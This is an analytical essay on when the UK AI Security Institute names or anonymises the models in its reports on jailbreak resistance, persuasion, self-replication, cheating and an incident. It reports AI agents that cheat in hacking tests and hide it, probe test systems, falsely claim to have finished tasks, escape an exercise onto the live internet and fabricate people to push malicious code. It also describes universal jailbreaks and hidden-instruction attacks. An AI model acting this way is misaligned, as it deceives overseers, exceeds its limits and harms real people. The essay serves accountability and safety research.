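When it published the report, the AI Security Institute said that it aimed to produce "regular editions" to keep the public up to date. In its press release, the government went further and called the report "now" a regular publication. As of late November 2026, the institute's blog listed no second edition. On 2 December, the institute still advertised the original report on its web page for a new single-topic study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The study examines whether monitors can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. The researchers found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

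The institute was still reporting trends, but one subject at a time. In May 2026 it published an update on hacking, and in July another on open models. In the July post, it reported that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It named two of the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Posts like these can appear sooner than a large report on every subject, but readers have to find them and put them together, and subjects without a new post are easy to miss.

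The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. On 1 December 2026 the institute described progress since April as "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two OpenAI models in the headline, had taken just over five hours to solve a test that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing.

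## Unnamed companies with weak safeguards

The missing names matter most in the trends report's chapter on safeguards, because weak safeguards belong to a particular product, and the company that makes it decided how much work to put into them.

### Model A and Model B

The AI Security Institute measured the safeguards of two leading systems by how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request. The expert needed 10 minutes for Model A and over seven hours for Model B, which the institute gave as about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The two attacks worked about equally well.

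The expert got past Model A's safeguards with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new attack for Model B. The ratio between the two times therefore depends partly on what had been published. Model A might have taken much longer if its weakness had not been public, and Model B might have taken only minutes if someone had published a weakness in it. The comparison also covers only one model on each side, so it is safer to read the result as minutes against most of a working day than as a precise factor of 40.

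The time an expert needs to develop an attack is also only a rough guide to danger. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on Model B. It cautioned that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### How much companies differ

The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards, so no company could claim that its product was secure. The companies' systems differed in how much time and skill an attacker needed to jailbreak them.

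Safeguards varied widely even among very recent releases. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some systems, while specialists needed many hours to break others. The AI Security Institute wrote that this difference was "usually driven by" how much effort and money a company had put into its defences and which systems it chose to give the best ones. A company may therefore have strong safeguards but leave them off some of its products, so a buyer would need to know the name of the product as well as the company.

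To check whether more capable models have better safeguards, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). This doesn't prove that company effort explains the rest, but it makes it hard for a company to argue that its safeguards will improve by themselves as its models do.

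Safeguards also varied by subject. The same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biology than for other harmful requests, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because a user can easily undo the training that makes them refuse and switch off any monitoring. Yet experts broke the less well-defended closed systems about as quickly as the open ones, even though the companies behind them kept full control of their models.

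The difference between companies persisted into 2026. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

The institute accepts that safeguards won't stop all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get, giving society time to prepare. If one accepts this argument, products with weak safeguards matter more, because the delay is shorter if an attacker can switch to one that is equally capable.

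If company effort explains most of the difference, readers will want to know which companies made the effort. The institute holds companies in general responsible, so each one can assume that readers have another in mind.

### Whether safeguards are improving

The UK government wrote in its press release that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", which it called "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute's summary describes "a 40x difference" between two models. Such a difference can exist between two companies' products even if neither product has improved.

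One can easily be mistaken for the other. Suppose the institute tests two developers' models in January and again in July.

| Developer | Time to jailbreak in January | Time to jailbreak in July |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Y | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the Institute publishes Y's result from January and X's from July without names, readers will see a 42-fold rise, although neither developer has improved. If one developer made both models, the rise is real, but it isn't evidence about any other company. Readers of the trends report can't tell which case applies.

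"Model generations" suggests successive versions of one product, though it could also mean successive waves of models across the industry. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* went further, describing a rise "across multiple model generations", but the comparison included only two models.

The institute is partly responsible for this reading. It introduced the two tests as an example of progress in "certain AI systems", right after describing layers of safeguards that several companies had added. But it also warned that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. The government reduced this warning to a remark that protection "still varies across companies".

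The institute could have told readers whether they were looking at an improvement by stating whether the same developer had made both models. This would not have identified the company, because there are several large developers.

An account that names the company gives better evidence of improvement. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of the programs that screen conversations.

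OpenAI reported the institute's view that the full system had been "substantially strengthened". By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account. This is evidence that one developer improved over a few months, which the comparison of Model A and Model B can't provide. But it is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no jailbreak times that readers could compare with anyone else's.

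According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. So some companies' defences against biological misuse probably improved that year. This is not enough to show that safeguards are improving in general, because the institute found much less progress for certain systems, other kinds of misuse and open-weight models.

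### What a company gains by improving

Unnamed results also reduce the public recognition a company can gain by strengthening its safeguards. If the institute published only the average safeguards score of five developers, a developer that raised its own score by 20 points would raise the average by only 4.

A best-so-far line doesn't move unless the developer overtakes the leader. The table shows an invented case in which each of the five developers in turn improves by 20 points while the other four stay the same.

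| Developer | Old score | New score | Change in the average | Change in the best-so-far line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 100 | +4 | +20 |
| Q | 70 | 90 | +4 | +10 |
| R | 60 | 80 | +4 | 0 |
| S | 50 | 70 | +4 | 0 |
| T | 40 | 60 | +4 | 0 |

The line rewards P, which already had the best safeguards, but not T, whose product attackers would choose. If the institute published named scores, each of the five companies would see a rise of 20 beside its own name.

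An average also spreads the credit for one company's improvement across all the companies in it. Suppose one of five companies raises its score by 20 points, which raises the average by 4, and each point of public credit is worth £1 million to a company. If the institute publishes only the average, readers credit all five equally, and each gains £4 million. With named results, the company that improved would gain £20 million. If the work costs £10 million, it pays for itself only when the institute publishes names. Blame spreads in the same way when a company neglects its safeguards. If its score falls by 20 points, the average falls by 4, and readers also blame the four companies that did nothing wrong.

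In the trends report, the institute compares jailbreak times for a few models it picked, and gives no average or best-so-far line. Most developers therefore have even less to gain, since a company whose model isn't in the comparison can't affect the result.

Public credit is only one reason to improve. The institute tells developers about their own weaknesses in private, and a company may fix them because it wants to prevent harm, fears a lawsuit or has a large customer asking questions. OpenAI evidently did much work without waiting for a public ranking. The calculation measures only how much weaker the public incentive becomes.

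Companies can also publish their own good results, as OpenAI did, and stay silent about bad ones, so anonymity most benefits the companies with the weakest safeguards. Readers can't infer a bad result from a company's silence, because the institute may never have tested that company.

### Whether names would help attackers

Model A shows why a government body might withhold a name. If the institute had announced that a particular chatbot's safeguards could be bypassed in 10 minutes through a publicly known weakness, attackers would have learned which product to use and that they didn't need to devise a new method. This would have helped novices more than skilled attackers, who could try a known weakness on ten products in under two hours at 10 minutes each.

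The usual alternative is to tell the company privately, so it can fix the weakness before attackers learn of it. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, encourages organisations to let people report weaknesses to them directly. Private reporting protects the public only if the company acts on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

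Attackers gain much less from knowing a company's name once it has repaired the weakness. The trends report covers models released up to October 2025. Model A was apparently older than Model B, and if it came out six months earlier, it had been available since April 2025 at the latest. The institute published more than seven months after that, which seems long enough to fix a weakness that was already public, but it didn't say whether the company had done so. It had a better reason not to name the very recent systems that basic attacks defeated, because their developers might still have been working on repairs.

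Another answer is to publish names without technical detail. The institute had already published the times, the kind of misuse and the fact that the weakness in Model A was public, all without describing an attack. Adding a name would have revealed nothing more about the method. However, an attacker who knows the product can look up the rest while the weakness remains open, so most of the protection comes from withholding the name until the weakness is repaired.

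It can be hard to tell when a product has been fixed. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system, so fixing one probably leaves others. If the institute named products only once they had no weaknesses, it would never name any. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples.

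A workable rule would be to name a company once it has repaired the particular weakness, or after a fixed period if it is slow. Computer security has long worked roughly this way. Since 1988 a coordination centre, CERT/CC, has taken reports of software weaknesses, helped companies agree on repairs and published warnings afterwards, and no company can suppress a finding forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI. Researchers would keep the dangerous answers and the full text of their attacks secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set period. An independent body would publish figures for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

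Current practice is often more secretive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of an Anthropic reward programme that forbid participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. OpenAI's programme has a similar rule. Anthropic also has a newer programme for jailbreaks related to hacking, in which researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the stricter agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from being free to publish, but Anthropic's newer programme suggests that at least one developer can accept publication.

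Open-weight models don't fit the rule, because a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. But attackers know they can easily remove these models' safeguards, so naming one reveals little to them.

The institute might also lose access to companies' systems if it named them. OpenAI had given testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. It had also shown them the reasoning of its internal monitoring programs and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A company that expected a bad public result might refuse such help. However, testers need it least for the weakest systems, because a basic attack works from an ordinary account. The institute could test those products as a customer and name them after giving notice, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers' terms of use forbid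 this kind of probing. A greater difficulty is that a company with weak safeguards may also be supplying unreleased models for the institute's hacking and biology tests, and could stop supplying them if it were named.

### The institute's posts of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, three months before the trends report, the institute addressed part of this question in *From bugs to bypasses*, a post with the National Cyber Security Centre about applying the methods of software security to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies welcomed programmes in which developers invite outsiders to report ways around their safeguards. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They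 also warned that a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

The "public disclosure" in the magazine's headline means that members of the public report to companies, not that the public is told which products are weak. The two bodies left open how much to tell the public, listing "How public and open should such programs be?" among the questions that needed more research.

On 13 September the AI Security Institute published a short post on working with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute wrote that it was "pleased" the companies had described the collaboration, and referred readers to their websites for details. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses the institute's US partner, did the same. The institute supported naming the companies in these two cases, but let the companies do it.

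Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how much a company can reveal about weaknesses in its own safeguards. It names two of the models involved, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and gives more detail than the institute's later trends report about the kinds of attack that British and American government testers used. Anthropic wrote that it had patched some weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards in response to another. It also disclosed that the testers had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences.

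Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a jailbreak time, so readers can't compare their results with each other or with those for Model A and Model B. The institute named both as examples of companies that had added new safeguards, which is only weak evidence that Model B came from one of them and doesn't help identify Model A. Both companies had fixes to report, but a company whose model was jailbroken in 10 minutes and still had the same weakness would have little reason to volunteer a similar account.

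## Research papers and the names they give or withhold

The trends report also uses letters in its persuasion chart, which labels the models A, B and C. The institute's own researchers had already named these models in a published paper, but outsiders can't look up which companies made the two models with the very different jailbreak times.

### Looking up Models A, B and C

The chart comes from a study of how well AI can change people's political opinions. Researchers from the institute and several universities had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The researchers also used a language model to rate the accuracy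 of 466,769 claims the models made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) released the results in July 2025 as a preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and published them in *Science* that December. They named every model and gave dates for the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they compared. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute.

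One of their main findings was that models persuaded people best when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be persuasive, but the most persuasive models then made many more false claims. The AI Security Institute included a version of this result in the trends report, under a caption almost identical to the paper's, but removed the names.

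| Wording in the trends report | Wording in the paper |
|---|---|
| The most persuasive models, "Models A and C" | GPT-4o of March 2025 and GPT-4.5 |
| "Model B" | GPT-4o of August 2024 |
| "Study 2 and Study 3's frontier models" | GPT-4.5 in Study 2 and Grok-3 in Study 3 |

Model B is therefore the older GPT-4o. The captions don't show which of the other two is Model A, but comparing the paper's accuracy figures with the bars in the trends report should. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second of the three studies and from 82% to 72% in the third.

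All three models belong to OpenAI, and two of them are versions of the same product. Someone who saw only the letters could easily assume the chart compared three companies.

Removing the names also made one statement less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that GPT-4.5 in the second study and xAI's Grok-3 in the third were about as accurate as much smaller models. The institute's wording suggests that this was true of all the frontier models in those studies, but the second study also included GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

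The letters can't have been meant to keep the names secret, because the names had been public for five months and the caption directs readers to the paper. On 4 December, the day *Science* published the study, the Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the authors worked, named GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3 in its announcement. In its own blog post that day, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI referred to the two versions of GPT-4o as "two versions of the same frontier model". The most likely explanation for the letters is that AISI had decided to name no models in the trends report and applied the rule even where the names were already public. But few readers of a long government report look up its sources, and those who don't won't find out that more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second study were inaccurate.

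The study also provides a little evidence about whether the institute loses access by naming models. Its staff put their names to a paper that was unflattering to OpenAI, and the institute was still testing OpenAI's models the following spring. But the researchers seem to have used these models much as any paying customer could, so OpenAI had no special access to withdraw from this study. A company might also mind a poor result on political accuracy less than a published weakness in its safeguards.

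### RepliBench

The same method doesn't work for the trends report's chart of self-replication skills, which shows Models A to E. The tasks come from RepliBench, a set of 20 self-replication tests that the institute introduced in spring 2025.

AISI reported results for "seven frontier models" in its blog post on the *RepliBench* tests, but did not name any of them in the text. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests, and on the hardest versions of nine. All the models failed a test that required them to fool an identity check with a fabricated photograph and ID card.

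The institute refers readers of the trends report to this earlier work, but they can't use it to identify Models A to E. The chart shows the five best models from the third quarter of 2025, months after the first results, and new models had probably displaced some of the original seven by then. The institute had published the same persuasion data twice, with and without names, whereas for self-replication it had published two separate rounds of testing, and readers couldn't work out which models were in the second round from those in the first.

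TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities in AI, lists a score of 68% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its *RepliBench* page. That score matches neither of the institute's figures for its best model, 15 out of 20 (75%) and nine out of 20 (45%), so it doesn't prove that Claude was that model. According to the site, the entry hasn't been updated for 13 months. The institute published newer results in that time, but a score for "Model C" is of little use to a website that lists scores by model.

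### Eleven papers and posts compared

The table lists these documents alongside others from 2024 to 2026. For titles marked †, it relies on the one-line summaries in AISI's blog index, so the full documents may contain more names. A dash means the source used doesn't give the information.

| Title and subject | Date | Models | Labels | Already public? | Reason for omitting names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
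| *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (biology, chemistry, cyber and others) | May 2024 | 5 | Colours | Yes | None |
| *RepliBench*, blog post (self-replication) | Spring 2025 | 7 | No names in the text | — | None |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, paper (persuasion) | July 2025 | 19 | Named | Yes | Names given |
| *Investigating models for misalignment*† (unwanted behaviour) | November 2025 | 3 | Named | One was a pre-release version | Names given |
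| *How do AI models persuade?*, blog post (persuasion) | December 2025 | 19 | No names in the text | Yes | None |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations*, part on fraud and data leaks (evaluation method) | January 2026 | 4 | Letters | — | Results were not the main focus |
| *How do frontier AI agents perform in multi-step cyber-attack scenarios?*† (cyber) | Early 2026 | 7 | No names | — | — |
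| *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*† (evaluation method) | July 2026 | — | No names | — | — |
| *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*† (cyber) | July 2026 | — | Two open models named, closed ones not | Yes | — |
| *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*† (cyber) | July 2026 | — | Kimi K3 named, American models not | — | — |
| *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*† (biology) | October 2026 | — | No names | — | — |

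Neither the subject of the research nor whether a model was already publicly available explains when the institute names models. The persuasion paper and the persuasion post describe the same experiments, but only the paper gives the models' names. In May 2024 the institute withheld the names of five models that anyone could use, and in November 2025 it named a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that it had tested before release.

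The institute's joint work with outside partners names models in some cases and withholds the names in others. The institute wrote the persuasion paper with university researchers and the Kimi K3 assessment with its American partner, and both name models. But it also took part in the joint exercise on AI agents with official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, and the four models in the part led by Singapore appear as Models A to D. University co-authors may matter more than official ones, because scientists expect to be able to repeat one another's experiments, but one paper is too little to establish that.

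Whether the institute names a model seems to depend mostly on the kind of document. It names a model when the model is the subject, as in its reports on particular models' hacking abilities. When it uses models as a sample to draw a general conclusion, it often leaves them unnamed, especially in material for a wide audience. The persuasion paper, which was written for other scientists, is an exception.

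The summaries of the two cyber posts from July 2026 may show another pattern. The three models they name, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, all come from Chinese companies, while competing models appear only as "frontier closed models" or "leading US frontier closed weight models". The institute could be more careful with companies whose cooperation it needs, but a short summary of a post about open or Chinese models would probably follow the same pattern anyway, so this is weak evidence of such caution.

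### What missing names cost other researchers

To check a study by repeating it, scientists need to know exactly what the original researchers tested. Hackenburg and colleagues named the models and published their code and materials, so another team could run the same conversations with the same models for as long as the developers keep them available.

Even a product's name may not be enough to replicate a result. The two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people's opinions. The researchers' statistical model predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. A team that knew only that the original study had used GPT-4o might test the weaker version, get a much smaller effect and wrongly conclude that the first result was a mistake. A team that had only "a frontier model" or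 "Model A" to go on wouldn't even know which product to test.

Names also help readers notice results that need explaining. When told to use facts, GPT-4.5 made accurate claims 56% of the time in the second study and 72% in the third. With such a large difference for one model, a careful reader would want to know whether the researchers had changed their methods or OpenAI had changed the model. If each study had used a new letter instead of the model's name, readers would have assumed the figures came from two different models and seen nothing odd.

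Readers can also use the persuasion paper to check the trends report. The institute wrote in that report that larger models were more persuasive, both among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way and among closed ones trained by companies. In the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues found this only for the first group, where a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.8 points more. For the companies' models the estimate was 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to +1.9, so they found no reliable link. The scores for named models show why. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although researchers believe those two models are considerably larger. Most of the institute's results have no public paper, so outsiders can't check its summaries of them in this way.

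Unusual behaviour is hard to follow up when the model is not named. During the first RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. Like refusals, such behaviour can hide a model's ability, so other researchers would want to know which models did this and look for it in their own records.

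Missing names also make it difficult to combine studies. Suppose one team finds that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive, and another finds the opposite. If both teams name their models, readers can see whether the results conflict or only describe different models. A researcher who pools studies of unnamed models may also count the same model more than once and think the evidence is broader than it is.

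The two sets of RepliBench results are hard to compare. In spring 2025, the institute counted how often a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In the trends report, it gave the average success rate over all attempts and used only 11 of the 20 tests. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it would score about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) on the first measure and 10% on the second. If the institute had named a model that appeared in both rounds, outsiders could have used it to judge how the two scales relate. Without one, they can't tell how much of any difference between the rounds comes from better models and how much from a different way of counting.

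### When a paper about a method needs no names

Researchers usually justify withholding model names by saying that their paper is about how to test AI rather than about the models tested. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, their paper on the joint exercise on agents, that "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus". They wanted to learn how to run such tests well across nine languages.

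This position is reasonable for much of their work. In the Singapore-led part, they gave two models 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, a file that the model had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Two more models then judged whether the first two had behaved safely, and people checked those judgements. Many of the lessons concern problems that any tester would face, such as which parts of a computer tool to translate into Telugu or Kiswahili, and would be the same whoever made Model A.

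The testers also supplied some of the facts that a reader would otherwise look up. They describe Model B, for instance, as a smaller open-weight model whose developer supports English, French and Hindi but none of the other languages in the exercise. That description helps explain a poor result in Korean better than the model's name would. It could also help a reader identify the model, by comparing it with the languages that developers list for their open models.

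The defence works less well for the two judges. The testers measured how often each judge disagreed with human reviewers. Model D's developer supports only English, but the exercise needed judgements in eight other languages. The judge's name is part of the method for anyone planning a similar test, because they have to choose a judge and would benefit from knowing which model had been tried and how often it was wrong.

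A simple way to decide whether a model's name matters is to ask whether the conclusion would still hold with a different model. It should for optstop, a free tool the institute released in 2026 to end a test early once the results are precise enough, because others can try it on any model to see whether it works. The answer is less clear for RepliBench. Its breakdown of self-replication into four abilities is useful whichever models the institute tested, but the finding that the best model could probably manage 15 of the 20 tests is only about that model.

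Leaving out the names is even harder to justify in work on cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. That warning is useful to anyone who designs tests, but researchers who have already published model scores also need to know which models cheated, because some of those scores may be too high.

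## Reports that name the model, 2024 to 2026

The institute's full post on cheating names models, although the one-line summary in its blog index leaves them out. The institute had already been publishing some results under models' names for 20 months when the post appeared. Several of the named results from 2026 were unfavourable to the developer, so they are better evidence than the earlier ones of whether developers will tolerate being named.

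### The first named reports

The AI Security Institute began reporting on named models in joint work with its American counterpart. It lists a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 19 November 2024, and another on OpenAI's o1, from 18 December. The two bodies had tested both models before release, so the developers must have agreed to the tests, though not necessarily to the reports. Both models were on the market by the time the reports came out, so naming them revealed no product secrets.

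Six months before the first joint report, the institute had withheld the names of five publicly available models and labelled them by colour. One difference is that each joint report covered a single model, and it would have been odd for a report on one model, written with another government, not to name it.

On 26 November 2025 the institute reported on alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The snapshot may differ from the version on sale. Three weeks later the institute published its trends report without attaching a model's name to any result. It was therefore naming models in some reports and not in others, and in 2026 it mainly changed how often it named them.

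### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and suggested that it was too dangerous for public release. Outsiders could not simply buy access to check this claim, but the institute was able to test the model and published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, "Cooling Tower",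 which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

The institute's simulated networks had no defenders and little defensive software, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

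It also named the models in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. The caption of one chart of hacking scores, which went back to November 2022, named GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 4 Opus. The institute had published a similar chart with unlabelled points four months earlier, in the trends report. A reader could try to identify some of those points by comparing the two charts, though changes in the tests or in the computing power allowed could make the matches wrong.

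In the institute's May results, Mythos Preview's score on the 32-step network had doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Because the name stayed the same, readers could see that the result had changed and ask why. The model or the test conditions might have changed, or the difference might have been luck. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. Ranking products on so few attempts is also risky. GPT-5.5's 3 in 10, for example, is too close to Mythos Preview's 6 in 10 to prove that GPT-5.5 was the weaker model.

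AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 around the start of May. It described the OpenAI model as one of the strongest it had tested on hacking and the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations. In the trend update that followed, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models' results marked the start of a new, faster trend.

Because the institute named Mythos Preview, outsiders could compare its results with Anthropic's claims and with other models, which labels such as "Model A" and "Model B" would have prevented. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, used the institute's findings to argue that it was still unclear whether the model was as threatening as Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gathered all the public evidence it could find on the same question. It noted the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview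 on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

Neither report proves that developers will accept bad publicity, however. A high hacking score is alarming, but it also makes the product look powerful, and in Anthropic's case it partly supported what the company had already said. Results about how a model behaves are a harder test of that, since no company wants to advertise a model that breaks rules.

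### Cheating in tests, July 2026

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer.

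The institute used another language model to search records of its hacking tests for attempts to cheat. It checked this monitor against cases people had already found. Because the monitor could miss some attempts, the institute treated its figures as minimums. The models named in the post are OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

All of the models tried to cheat some of the time. The institute charted each model's rate separately and found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It concluded that how a developer trains a model probably has a large effect. If that is right, developers have some control over the problem, and readers have a reason to ask each company about its own model.

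The institute could not have shown any of this with a single pooled rate. Readers would have learned that frontier models sometimes cheat, and might well have assumed that more capable models cheat more. A pooled rate also depends on how many tests each model takes. If one model cheats in 20% of its tests and another in 2%, the pooled rate is 11% when they take equal numbers of tests, but 3.8% when the second takes nine times as many.

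The models also differed in how they cheated and how they hid it. When asked afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 seldom left any written reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for itself how much reasoning to write down. That matters to a customer who plans to supervise the model by reading its reasoning, and it would not have been visible in an average across five models. Naming the models also let The Decoder, a news site about AI, report that GPT-5.6 Sol usually rejected forbidden actions, while Mythos Preview acknowledged some exceptions and considered them acceptable.

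Naming the models also lets readers see how much access each developer gave the institute. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It quoted the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI apparently gave it more access to the newer model. Both developers had clearly helped with the testing, but the institute did not say whether they had agreed to how it presented the results.

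The institute named five models in the post but not the one in what it called "a stand-out case", where readers would probably most have wanted a name. A mistake in the set-up had made the model's task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute wrote that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The institute gave no reason for withholding the name, though it may have thought that its own mistake made it unfair to single out a product.

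### The August 2026 incident

On 28 July, a week after publishing the study, the institute had a more serious case. Its security staff noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the test responsible within about an hour of the alert. The institute published its findings the following week in its *Incident Report*.

The test compared an old simulated network with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten attempts, an agent left the exercise and acted on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer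 refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

It attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both from a single attempt, to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the number of attempts for each model, so readers can work out how often each one went out of bounds.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts with an out-of-bounds action | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
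| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The pooled figure of 8% describes none of the groups well. It makes Mythos 5 look much better than it was and five other models look worse. The institute did not name those five in its post, so their developers got no public credit for models that had stayed within bounds.

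The separate rates are also rough. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. Agents also left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, so one attempt could influence the next. Nine bad attempts out of 43 are therefore weaker evidence than if each agent had started afresh.

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some attempts its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and nobody monitored the test as it ran. It also said that neither model was publicly available in the form it had tested. A headline saying that Mythos 5 attacked real people would be accurate but would omit this context, which is a fair argument against naming models carelessly. The institute addressed this by publishing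 the names and the explanation together.

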